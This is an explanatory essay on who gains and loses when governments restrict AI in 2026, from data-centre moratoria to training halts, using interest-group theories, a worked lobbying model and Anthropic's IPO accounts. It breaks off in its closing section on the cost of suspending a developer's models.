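# The political economy of restricting AI: company revenue, pension savings, users and the state

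## Which restrictions are at issue and who would lose by them

The political economy of restricting artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of who gains and who loses when a government limits the technology, and what the losers can do about it. A restriction here is any public rule that limits building, training, selling or using AI, from disclosure requirements to a complete halt. Companies that sell AI may lose revenue. Their shareholders, including millions of people saving for retirement, may lose part of the value of their holdings, and people who use AI may lose a service or pay more for it.

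Moratoriums on new data centres, the large computer halls where companies train and run AI models, became common in the United States during 2026. In North Carolina, more than 30 local governments had halted such projects since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. These moratoriums are modest compared with some of the bills now before Congress, but they are already in force, so it is possible to trace the loss from one of them.

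### A six-month stop in Maryland

On 12 June 2026 Marc Elrich, the elected executive of Montgomery County, on the edge of Washington, D.C., signed a moratorium that paused permit applications for new data centres for six months. Montgomery County (2026) cited the demands that the largest sites place on the electricity grid and water supplies. Elrich said that the moratorium was "not a ban" and that the county had no rules for data centres and needed time to write them, according to WTOP's *Montgomery County rolls out a 6-month moratorium on permits for data centers* (2026). In late July the county voted to lengthen the moratorium to 18 months, a compromise between six months and two years, according to Washington Examiner's *DMV counties push for pause on data center construction* (2026). Companies planning around a moratorium therefore have to allow for an extension.

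The developer loses most directly. Atmosphere Data Centers, a Californian company, was already working with county planners on a site at Dickerson, where a coal-fired power plant once stood. The planners may continue that work, but the county will not issue a permit while the moratorium lasts. A developer in that position keeps paying for land, staff and interest, and starts collecting rent later.

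How much this costs depends on how far a project has got. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, quote an estimate for Texas by Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, made after voters there elected a governor who had promised a statewide stop. He expected projects with power, permits and steel to carry on. Those with power but no state environmental permit would be delayed by 12 to 18 months, and those with neither would probably move to another state or be abandoned. Some companies avoid the loss altogether. Microsoft filed an application in Aurora, Colorado, hours before a moratorium there took effect, and residents learned of the application only days after the vote, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers* (2026).

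Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is one step further up the supply chain. Data centres brought in about 93 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Even so, an empty lot in Dickerson costs the company almost nothing while other buyers are waiting for the chips that Atmosphere cannot install. In Nvidia's results a year earlier (NVIDIA 2025), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of these chips that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and revenue has since doubled. Nvidia could no longer redirect its chips in this way if enough places adopted moratoria at once. It has committed itself to $390 billion of future supplies and manufacturing capacity, which makes sense only if its customers have somewhere to put the chips.

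If a retired teacher's pension fund owns Nvidia shares and they fall, her monthly payment stays the same. Like most American public employees, she has a defined-benefit pension, which promises a set income, so the employer or the taxpayer covers investment losses. Her fund's exposure, meaning the share of its wealth that would lose value if AI companies did, may be around a tenth, based on the Equable Institute's estimate for state and local funds, reported in UA.News' *Fundusze emerytalne mają do 706,6 mld dolarów w akcjach AI*. A fall in the shares would increase the fund's shortfall, and the loss may finally reach pupils at her old school, because states, cities and schools may then have to pay in more, at the expense of taxpayers or services, as Anthony Randazzo, who runs the institute, warns.

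Her neighbour is in a different position. He has a 401(k), a defined-contribution pension whose owner bears the investment losses. Many of these pensions are invested in index funds, which buy every share on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, usually in proportion to each company's market value. The neighbour never chose Nvidia and cannot drop it without leaving the fund. If the fund falls, he sees the loss on his next statement, but it does him lasting harm mainly if he has to sell soon. Duren reports in *AI stocks have slid in aftermath of the midterms* that advisers distinguish in this way between people near withdrawal and people with decades to go.

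Moratoria are least likely to affect users, because current chatbot use does not depend on data centers that have yet to be built. If moratoria delayed a large part of the planned capacity, companies might later ration access, raise prices or hold back new features. This is an inference from the scarcity of chips, and a moratorium in one county would be far too small to affect anyone's subscription.

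### The ladder of restrictions

The table lists six kinds of restriction, including data-centre limits, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest in legal terms. Deployment means making a trained system available to customers or the public, as distinct from training it.

| Restriction | Who loses first | How soon | Present income or expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | AI developers | When the duty starts | A small charge on present income |
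| Mandatory testing | Developers with a new model; users waiting for it | At the next release | Mostly growth, through delay |
| Bans on particular uses | Sellers and users of that one application | When the ban starts | Present income, in one line of business |
| Limits on data centres | Site developers, then chip makers and AI companies | Months for the site, years for the rest | Growth |
| Suspension of a deployed model | Its developer and its users | The same day | Present income |
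| Halt to training | Investors, then chip makers and developers | Share prices at once, revenue later | Growth |

In the last two rows, the heavier measure, a halt to training, reduces current income less than suspending a deployed model does. Customers keep the models they have during a halt, so this year's sales can be unaffected. The share price can still fall the same day, because it reflects the profits that buyers expect over many years, and investors now expect better models to come late or never. Suspending a deployed model cuts off existing revenue, and users feel it within minutes.

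Estimates of that loss usually start from the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A developer that sold $1 billion of services last month has a run rate of $12 billion, although it has not earned that much in any year and may never do so. Suspending all its sales for one month would cost it about $1 billion, plus whatever it loses from customers who do not come back. Using the run rate as the cost of that suspension would overstate the loss about twelvefold.

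Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute builds his proposal around this difference. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a regime under which governments prohibit training above a set amount of computing power but let existing systems run. One reason he gives for leaving those systems alone is that doing so causes less material loss and political difficulty. Where states do not trust each other's monitoring, he considers switching off the chips altogether as a last resort, but concedes that this would destroy the economic benefit of existing models and make restraint much more expensive. He argues for acting early partly because restraint means giving up more as firms, armed forces and households come to depend on AI.

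His paper also covers the mildest restrictions. He recommends that developers report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips to governments, and describes his recommendations as relatively cheap today. Voluntary standards are weaker still. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill reported by Common Dreams, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The bill is not a restriction in the sense used here, and it would not necessarily make anyone lose.

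Real proposals usually combine more than one level of restriction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop data center construction until Congress passes laws that meet many conditions, including federal review and approval of AI products before release. The bill would also forbid upgrades at existing sites, so it would hurt companies that already have data centers. New York's July order is narrower. It suspends state environmental permits for one year for new projects of roughly 50 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026).

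The strictest proposal is a bill that Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break it would face up to 20 years in prison. Heffernan (2026), in the hostile commentary *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, writes that the pause would forbid training any system with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, or modifying such a system. He adds that neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote by early November.

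How restrictive this bill is depends on its definition of superintelligence. The definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and the bill bans both developing and deploying such systems. Read broadly, it could cover models already on sale. The bill would then suspend those models as well as halt training, so companies would lose the income they now earn from them and users would lose access.

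### Three constituencies and the state

A constituency is a group whose shared stake in a policy can make it act politically. Companies, investors and users could each form one, but they are not equally ready to act. A company knows its own accounts and employs people to deal with government. Companies do not always want the same thing, though, and a developer with a finished data centre may benefit from a rule that stops its rivals from building one. Investors include founders with fortunes at stake, but also pension savers, such as teachers, who may not know that they own AI shares. Among users, a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around one model stands to lose far more from a suspension than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

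The state is a fourth interested party, since it imposes the restriction and also bears some of the cost. When Minneapolis adopted a six-month moratorium on large data centres, Mayor Jacob Frey argued that a data centre might help the city recover lost tax base. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reports both. National governments also have strategic interests, which may differ from what a county wants.

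Political scientists distinguish two ways in which business influences such decisions. Instrumental power comes from what business does: lobbying, donating, advertising and suing. Developers have challenged data-centre moratoria in court, and several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced theirs in response, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Structural power is influence that business has without acting, because governments fear losing investment, jobs and tax revenue. Two North Carolina legislators, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, expressed that fear when they argued in a newspaper that jobs and revenue would go to Virginia or Georgia if their own state refused. In practice the two kinds of power overlap. When the head of the North Carolina Chamber told Carolina Journal that "capital flows where it is wanted", he was using instrumental power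 to remind officials that the state could lose investment.

### From a loss to a change of policy

The claim that no government will pass a restriction because it would cost investors a lot of money depends on four conditions. The loss has to exist, the people who bear it have to notice it and blame the restriction, they have to act on it, and officials have to change course because they did.

Different evidence bears on each link. Company accounts, holdings data and event studies show whether there is a loss and who bears it. Event studies estimate the effect of news by comparing share returns with the returns expected without it. Experiments that give people shares and then ask about their politics test whether owners notice and care. Users' behaviour when they lose access is evidence about both blame and action. Lobbying registers, election spending and court filings record action but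 give little evidence of whether it worked. That evidence comes from the histories of particular rules, government statements and the record of earlier restrictions on other industries. Theory helps predict which losers will manage to organise.

The weakest part of the case about savers may be the assumption that they would blame restrictions for their losses. UA.News reports that Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November 2026. In those weeks, many candidates who had promised to restrict data centres won midterm elections, and Huang suddenly resigned, though the board reinstated him on 23 November. A 401(k) owner therefore had at least two possible explanations for a loss, and only one of these involved restricting AI.

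Structural power means that a possible loss can influence officials even if no one else has noticed it, assigned blame or acted. A governor who expects investment to leave may drop a bill before any lobbyist calls. An empty lobbying register is therefore poor evidence that business had no influence. A politician who cites jobs when opposing a rule may have opposed it anyway, so citing jobs doesn't prove that business influenced him.

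People call AI restrictions "unpopular" without saying with whom, which causes confusion. CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* reports that American voters passed at least 44 of 47 measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026, and that AI shares dropped sharply two days later as investors worried about the political shift. Measures can be popular with voters and unpopular with investors, even though many people are both. Users' silence about data centres, from which they lose nothing today, doesn't show how they would react if a model they rely on were suspended.

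People who lose when there is no restriction, such as residents who fear higher electricity bills, also put pressure on officials, and officials respond to them too. According to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026), David Crowley, who won the race for governor of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centres but later supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, although data centres were not among the top issues for most voters.

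## Theory: when the losers from a rule can block it

Suppose one rule would cost a single AI company $1 billion and another would cost ten million users $100 each. The total losses are equal, but most theories of interest groups predict that the first rule will meet far more resistance. They disagree about how much that resistance achieves, and about whether companies need to do anything to get the outcome they want.

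### Few losers and many losers

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) challenged the assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. His premise is that each person compares the burden of acting with the difference their own action would make. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. If the tariff passes, they all receive the higher price, whether or not they paid for the lobbying. One farmer's dues are very unlikely to determine whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money.

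The same arithmetic applies to the two AI rules. Suppose a $5 million campaign would make either rule one percentage point less likely to pass. The campaign is worth $10 million to the company, so the company will pay for it. It is also worth $10 million to the users as a group, but each user would gain only $1, and would gain it even if somebody else paid.

Olson identified two ways out of this difficulty. A group may be small enough for each member to notice what the others do, or it may have selective incentives, which reward or punish people individually according to whether they contribute. The American Farm Bureau grew because its members got priority for advice from government-paid agricultural agents, and its lobbying was a by-product of that service. When an agreement limited the agents' work for the Bureau, membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the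 Bureau was winning more legislation for farmers than before. An AI company with millions of subscribers may have a similar advantage, because they joined for the chatbot and the company can contact them all at little cost if a rule threatens it.

Olson thought that a single industry had disproportionate power over questions that mattered mainly to it, because nobody else had organised, but less power over questions that divided a whole country. On those, it had to face unions and other large organisations. Business as a whole is also a large group with a free-rider problem. The National Association of Manufacturers relied on about 5 per cent of its members for half its money, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. By this reasoning, AI developers should do well in a dispute over the wording of a testing standard and less well in one over electricity bills.

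The AI industry also has a few very large firms, which should help it to organise. Bombardini, who studied lobbying over trade, observes that industries whose firms differ more in size receive more protection from imports. That fits Olson's point that a group member with a big enough stake will pay for a common benefit alone, while smaller members get it free.

### Rules that some companies want

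Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. Industries seek the use of public powers to improve their position, and politicians can provide it in exchange for campaign money, votes or later employment. Producers usually win because they are fewer and better informed than consumers, an argument ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Economists later called this regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Stigler did not use that phrase in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

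The theory implies that some AI companies may want to be restricted. Carrigan and Coglianese note that, in Stigler's account, firms can use regulation to keep competitors out. If a mandatory test cost $20 million per model, a developer with billions in revenue could afford it, but a start-up probably could not. The restriction might then pass with the support of companies that appear to lose by it.

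Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), also gave consumers some weight. In his model, politicians want support from both sides and favour producers only until the next concession would lose more votes than it gains. The expected result is a compromise. Peltzman later wrote that even rules with real benefits can favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples. Established companies can afford the required proof that new drugs are safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the market after the American bank reforms of 2010. Stigler's own version claims too much, as a critical essay in ProMarket argues, because it is hard to reconcile with rules that industries opposed but failed to block.

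### Influence without lobbying

Unlike the influence described in these accounts, structural power doesn't require anybody to lobby or pay. Charles Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) explains how it works. Governments can't order private companies to invest. If a reform makes investment less attractive, each company cuts back for its own reasons, without any conspiracy, unemployment rises, and voters blame whoever holds office. Officials who foresee this automatic punishment may never propose the reform.

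Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this claim with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found it too strong. Once a tax on shareholders' consumption is in force, a government can redistribute a large part of their income without reducing investment, because reinvested profits escape the tax. But if investors expect the tax before it begins, they withdraw profits while they can, and investment falls.

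This result applies only partly to AI. A moratorium on data centres forbids the investment itself, so no design can leave investment unchanged. The point about timing applies better. If a legislature debates a halt to training for two years, investors can withdraw throughout the debate, and the legislature sees the economic damage before it gets any benefit. A sudden restriction gives investors less opportunity to withdraw beforehand.

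Structural power also depends on whether companies can go elsewhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply or evade, the government decides whether to enforce, and companies may then leave the market. Meanwhile, governments compete with one another for AI investment. A threat to leave is more believable from a developer choosing between two counties than from one that would have to give up the whole American market, and a finished data centre can't move at all. Lindblom's mechanism should therefore be strongest in local and state politics and before construction starts.

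### Attention, and customers as allies

Business power may also vary with public attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted where few voters were paying attention. The subject was technical, officials relied on managers' expertise, and no politician expected to win votes by opposing the managers. When salience is high, meaning that voters care a lot about the issue, politicians have something to gain from overruling business, and expertise counts for less.

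Data centres are now a salient issue in many American towns, and voters passed most of the measures against them in November 2026. The technical content of a disclosure standard attracts much less attention. Culpepper's theory implies that companies will lose disputes over data centres more often than disputes over disclosure standards, even where the data-centre measure costs them more.

Public attention does not always hurt companies, though. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), argue that large platforms have a tacit alliance with consumers who rely on them every day. Politicians who restrict such a platform risk annoying millions of voters, so it may escape restriction even when the public is paying attention. Some platforms have also enlisted users in campaigns. The alliance weakens when a scandal makes people think as citizens rather than consumers.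 The argument applies to AI chatbots, which people use daily, but not to data centres, which provide no visible service to the people living near them.

### A worked example

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, model these trade-offs formally for tariffs. In their model, industries offer contributions to a government that cares about both the money and the welfare of voters. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, write the government's objective as G = aW + C, where W is public welfare, C is contributions and a is how much the government values a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If a is 10, an industry has to pay ten dollars for every dollar of harm that its tariff does to the public.

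The same reasoning works for a restriction on AI. Let the public gain B from it, for example through fewer accidents or lower electricity bills. An organised industry loses L, and unorganised users lose U. Everyone's gains and losses count towards welfare, so passing the restriction is worth a(B − L − U) to the government. The industry will pay up to L to stop it. The restriction therefore passes only if a(B − L − U) is greater than L, which rearranges to:

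B > U + L(1 + 1/a)

If L = 10 and U = 0, an impartial government would pass the restriction when B exceeds 10. With a = 4, B must exceed 12.5, and with a = 0.5 it must exceed 30. A restriction worth 20 would then pass when a = 4 and fail when a = 0.5, though its benefits are twice its costs.

The industry may have to pay far less than its full loss, because it only needs to compensate the government for the welfare given up. If B is 12, the payment is 8 when a = 4, but only 1 when a = 0.5. A small contribution is therefore poor evidence that little was at stake.

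If users also lose 5, the result depends on who is organised. A platform that organises its users adds their loss to the sum that lobbyists can offer, and the condition becomes B > (U + L)(1 + 1/a). In the last two rows of the table, people who gain from the restriction lobby for it.

| Who lobbies (L = 10) | B at which gains equal losses | B needed if a = 4 | B needed if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
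| Industry only, U = 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Industry only, U = 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Industry and its users, U = 5 | 15 | 18.75 | 45 |
| Industry against a rival firm that gains 6, U = 5 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Everyone, including the public that gains B, U = 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Organising the users raises the requirement by 10 when a = 0.5 but makes little difference when a = 4, because the government already gave their loss nearly its full weight. Platform campaigns should therefore matter most where governments are most open to pressure. In the last row, every citizen belongs to some lobby, so the lobbies' influence cancels out and the government does what is best overall. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) derive the same result for tariffs in *Protection for Sale*.

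The model needs no separate term for savers. When a company loses profits, its shares fall, and the pension fund's loss is already part of L, so adding it again would count the same money twice. If all the owners live abroad but the company can still lobby, their loss drops out of domestic welfare and the condition becomes B > U + L/a. With U = 0 and a = 4, B then needs to exceed only 2.5. Countries without large AI companies should therefore find restrictions easier to pass.

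Economists have tried to infer a from tariffs. Gawande and colleagues used data from 54 countries between 1988 and 2000. Their estimates range from 0.06 for Nepal to well above 10 for many rich countries, though those for Norway, Ireland and the Netherlands are lower than expected, between 3 and 5. The value of 0.5 lies between their estimates for Cameroon and Bolivia. Goldberg and Maggi used American trade barriers in 1983 and estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and about 0.02 on contributions. That makes a about 49, so B would need to exceed only 10.2.

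Taken literally, which they should not be, these figures suggest that in rich democracies contributions alone would seldom defeat a restriction whose benefits clearly exceeded its costs. Gawande and colleagues regard values above 50 as unreasonable for most countries. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which governments protect organised industries after a surge of imports. The usual test still produced results consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model, so it may not distinguish between the two explanations. A halt to AI training would also be a much larger matter than a tariff on one manufactured good.

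The model treats the industry as one payer, which assumes away Olson's problem. It counts the fear that companies will invest elsewhere only as a loss of welfare like any other. Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, objects that the model gives lobbies full control over the agenda, has them offer a price for every possible policy, and ignores how legislatures work. The worked version simplifies further by assuming that the restriction either passes or fails, whereas real legislatures often weaken a bill, and that everybody knows B, although nobody knows it for AI.

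The model also leaves out salience, since it holds a, the weight on welfare, fixed. A later model can supply it. *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) lets two parties compete for both votes and contributions. In Gawande and colleagues' account of the result, a rises with the ratio of informed to uninformed voters and falls as campaign spending becomes better at swaying the uninformed. If the uninformed share of voters drops from 80 to 50 per cent, that ratio rises from 0.25 to 1 and a quadruples. A government that began with a = 0.5 would then have a = 2, and the requirement in the first row would fall from 30 to 15. This is close to a numerical version of Culpepper's argument. It also suggests that a can differ between two AI bills before the same legislature.

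### Whether waiting makes control harder

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) deals with uncertainty about B. When a technology is new, society could change it easily but cannot foresee the harm. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses have adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

The model can illustrate the dilemma. If L is 2, U is 0 and a is 0.5 early on, the government will pass the restriction only if B exceeds 6. Officials know only that B is between 0 and 40. Ten years later they know that B is 20, but L has grown to 10 and U to 5. The government will now pass the restriction only if B exceeds 35, even though it is still worth having because B exceeds L + U, which is 15. Acting early would have avoided this outcome, but it would have been a mistake if B had turned out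 to be 1.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the same problem as a race between policymakers who are learning what to regulate and an industry that is becoming an interest group. Policymakers can learn much of what they need to know only as companies put AI to use, and as that use grows, revealing harms, the industry also gains the means to resist regulation. Callander argues that an interest group's power depends on how many votes the industry and its suppliers have, where those votes are located, how sympathetic the public is and how much money the group has. AI developers have money but relatively few employees, so construction workers, users and the towns that host data centres may matter more to them politically than their own staff.

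Callander expects political power to affect the technology as well. Companies that enter the market first can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later entrants then have a reason to copy those methods, even if others would work better. He proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is to separate politics from the market by giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong. The second is to shape the industry so that the firms with the most money are not also the firms with the most jobs and the most appealing message. He acknowledges that companies can capture an agency too, and the second remedy would need a legislature willing to impose it on them.

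Barnett argues that society's dependence on AI, public support for it, and the influence of AI companies will all hinder efforts to restrain it. He considers the dependence and public support difficult to reverse, but the companies' influence reversible. He does not argue for these ratings separately, so readers have to judge them from his reasons for expecting each obstacle.

On dependence, his reasons are that firms, armed forces and households increasingly rely on AI, that investors have committed money on the assumption of further progress, and that people may grow attached to AI assistants and companions. He allows that job losses and misuse could turn opinion against AI. These reasons support the rating better for some restrictions than for others. Dependence on existing services is a strong obstacle to suspending a deployed model, but a weaker one to the kind of halt to training that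 Barnett wants governments to remain able to impose, because those services would keep running. The main obstacle to a halt is the investment made in anticipation of better models. Investors can change their expectations quickly, although they can't recover what they have spent on buildings.

Barnett points out that AI companies choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it, and that the companies already lobby against regulation. He worries that they will use AI to persuade the public, and cites one documented case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. These are forms of instrumental power, much of which seems reversible, since legislatures can change the rules on donations and a company can lose its money or its reputation. A company also has structural power if hospitals and ministries can't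 operate without its systems, because officials will then hesitate to act against it even if it never lobbies again. That part of company influence lasts as long as the dependence does, so Barnett's rating of company influence as "reversible" looks too optimistic for it. He himself treats company influence as worsening the effects of dependence.

Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale offer a reason why resistance might not keep growing. Their *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021) distinguishes owners of assets that climate policy would devalue, such as oil fields and coal plants, from owners of assets that climate change itself would devalue, such as coastal property. Each group fights hardest when its assets might lose all their value. Changes in policy and in the climate alter the value of each group's assets, and with it the group's political strength.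 By analogy, owners of AI chips and of shares in AI developers should resist a halt to training much more fiercely than a reporting duty. If those assets lost much of their value for some other reason, their owners would have less money for politics and less left to defend. The analogy is weaker for people whose jobs suffer or whose electricity bills rise because of AI, since they usually own no asset that loses value as a result.

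Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, disputes that acting early is the safer course. He argues that legislators who write special rules for a new technology are guessing how it will develop, and that the best-organised companies will shape those rules in their favour. He would rely on general law, such as the law on fraud, contracts and compensation for injury, and let courts apply it case by case. Callander shares his fear of rules that protect the companies already in the market, but thinks delay makes them more likely. Dickinson's approach works best where a court can identify a victim and order compensation afterwards, and offers little against the catastrophic harms that concern Barnett.

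### The case for heeding the losers

In this model, a restriction that fails under pressure may have failed for good reasons. L and U are real losses of profits, savings and useful services, and any government that cares about welfare should count them. If a restriction would bring benefits of 8 and cost the industry 10, it should fail, and the lobbyists who oppose it are right. Lobbying does harm when B is higher than the total losses but too low to overcome the contributions. With L = 10, U = 0 and a = 4, this is the range from 10 to 12.5. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that the restriction was worth having, as well as that the industry opposed it and won.

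Officials can also learn from lobbying. A developer knows better than a legislator what a test would cost and whether it would detect anything, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. Callander cites his earlier work with H. Li, which found that a regulator has difficulty getting AI companies to reveal what they know about harm, and more difficulty when competition between them is stronger. He hopes competition will have the opposite effect in politics, because AI companies that want different rules may each reveal facts that their rivals would prefer to hide. The two claims are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether a more competitive AI industry would make regulators better informed.

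Opposition to the industry also matters. In the fourth row of the table, a rival firm that gains from the restriction cuts the benefit needed from 35 to 17 when a = 0.5. Unions, publishers or residents' groups could have the same effect. Like the industry, they lobby in their own interest. If the people who gain organise and the users who lose do not, a restriction can pass even though it does more harm than good. If everyone but the users is organised and a = 0.5, a restriction that causes losses of 15 would need a benefit of only about 11.7 to pass.

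### Predictions that conflict

These theories often predict the same result in a particular case, so a single example is poor evidence for any of them. The table lists questions on which they differ.

| Question | One prediction | A conflicting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Which restrictions fail? | Those whose losses fall on a few firms (Olson) | Those that few voters notice, whoever bears the losses (Culpepper) |
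| Do officials retreat before anyone lobbies? | Yes, if companies can invest elsewhere (Lindblom) | No, unless the restriction does more harm than good (Grossman and Helpman) |
| Do large developers oppose restrictions? | They support those that burden small rivals more (Stigler) | They oppose any that would devalue what they own (Colgan, Green and Hale) |
| Do users protect AI companies? | Only if somebody organises them (Olson) | Yes, because politicians fear their reaction in advance (Culpepper and Thelen) |
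| Is the same restriction harder to pass later? | Yes, as the industry and dependence on it grow (Callander, Barnett) | No, if harm becomes salient or the assets lose value (Culpepper; Colgan, Green and Hale) |

The first question is probably the easiest to test, because states and towns have considered many restrictions that differ in who loses and how much voters care. The second is harder, because a bill that nobody introduced leaves no record, so researchers would need to compare places that companies could easily leave with places they could not. The last may take longest to answer, because the AI industry's revenue, its user numbers and public concern about it have all grown together. If a restriction failed in 2025 and passed in 2027, researchers could not tell from that alone which of the three made the difference.

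## Company accounts: what each restriction would cost the developers

The examples above used an invented number for the industry's loss from a restriction. Outsiders can now estimate that loss for one leading developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and filled in most of the missing figures a week later. It then sold shares at a price that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed its papers confidentially in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), so the public still has no full accounts for it.

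### What the companies earn, spend and owe

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). But it made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to short-term purchases of computing capacity.

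The net loss is much larger, $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic can afford. About $72.4 billion of it is an accounting entry, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and when the company's value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

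OpenAI's figures are less certain. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. An unnamed source later told Reuters, in October, that annualised revenue was $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but the quarterly figures in it can be unaudited. The table separates the two.

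| Company | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, operating loss above $8 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic | Third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion, operating loss of $567 million | Company filing, quarterly |
| OpenAI | 2025 revenue of $13 billion, spending of $34 billion | Press report; no public accounts |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue of $50 billion, projected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026 | Unnamed source |
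| Nvidia | Latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, $390 billion of supply commitments | Company results, quarterly |

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have other businesses to rely on. After their first-quarter results, they together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

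Some of these companies also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft holds 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Files for IPO Just Days After Anthropic*. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stake by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. That is about 26 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under contracts without a fixed price. Many of the payments are due after 2030, and some continue until 2045.

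### Where each restriction enters the accounts

The next table shows which line of the accounts each of the six restrictions from the first section would affect first, with a figure from Anthropic for scale.

| Restriction | Line in the accounts | Scale at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Operating expenses | A few more staff among about 5,300 |
| Mandatory testing | Revenue from the next model | Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters |
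| Bans on particular uses | Revenue from one product or group of customers | Two customers bring in about a fifth of revenue |
| Limits on data centres | Cost of compute, then revenue growth | $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter |
| Suspension of a deployed model | Revenue | About $5.7 billion a month if every model stopped |
| Halt to training | Market value | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |

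A ban on one use of AI would normally cost a developer little, but the loss could be serious if the ban affected a very large customer. Two customers together bring in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft.

Limits on data centres would probably raise Anthropic's costs before they reduced its sales. The company already competes for compute with richer firms, many of which own data centres. If moratoria delayed enough new sites, the owners of existing ones could charge more, and Anthropic might have to make more short-term purchases like those that caused its third-quarter loss.

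### Thirty days without sales

Suppose a government suspended every model sold by a developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion, slightly below Anthropic's in the third quarter. The developer would lose about $5.3 billion in revenue over 30 days ($65 billion × 30/365).

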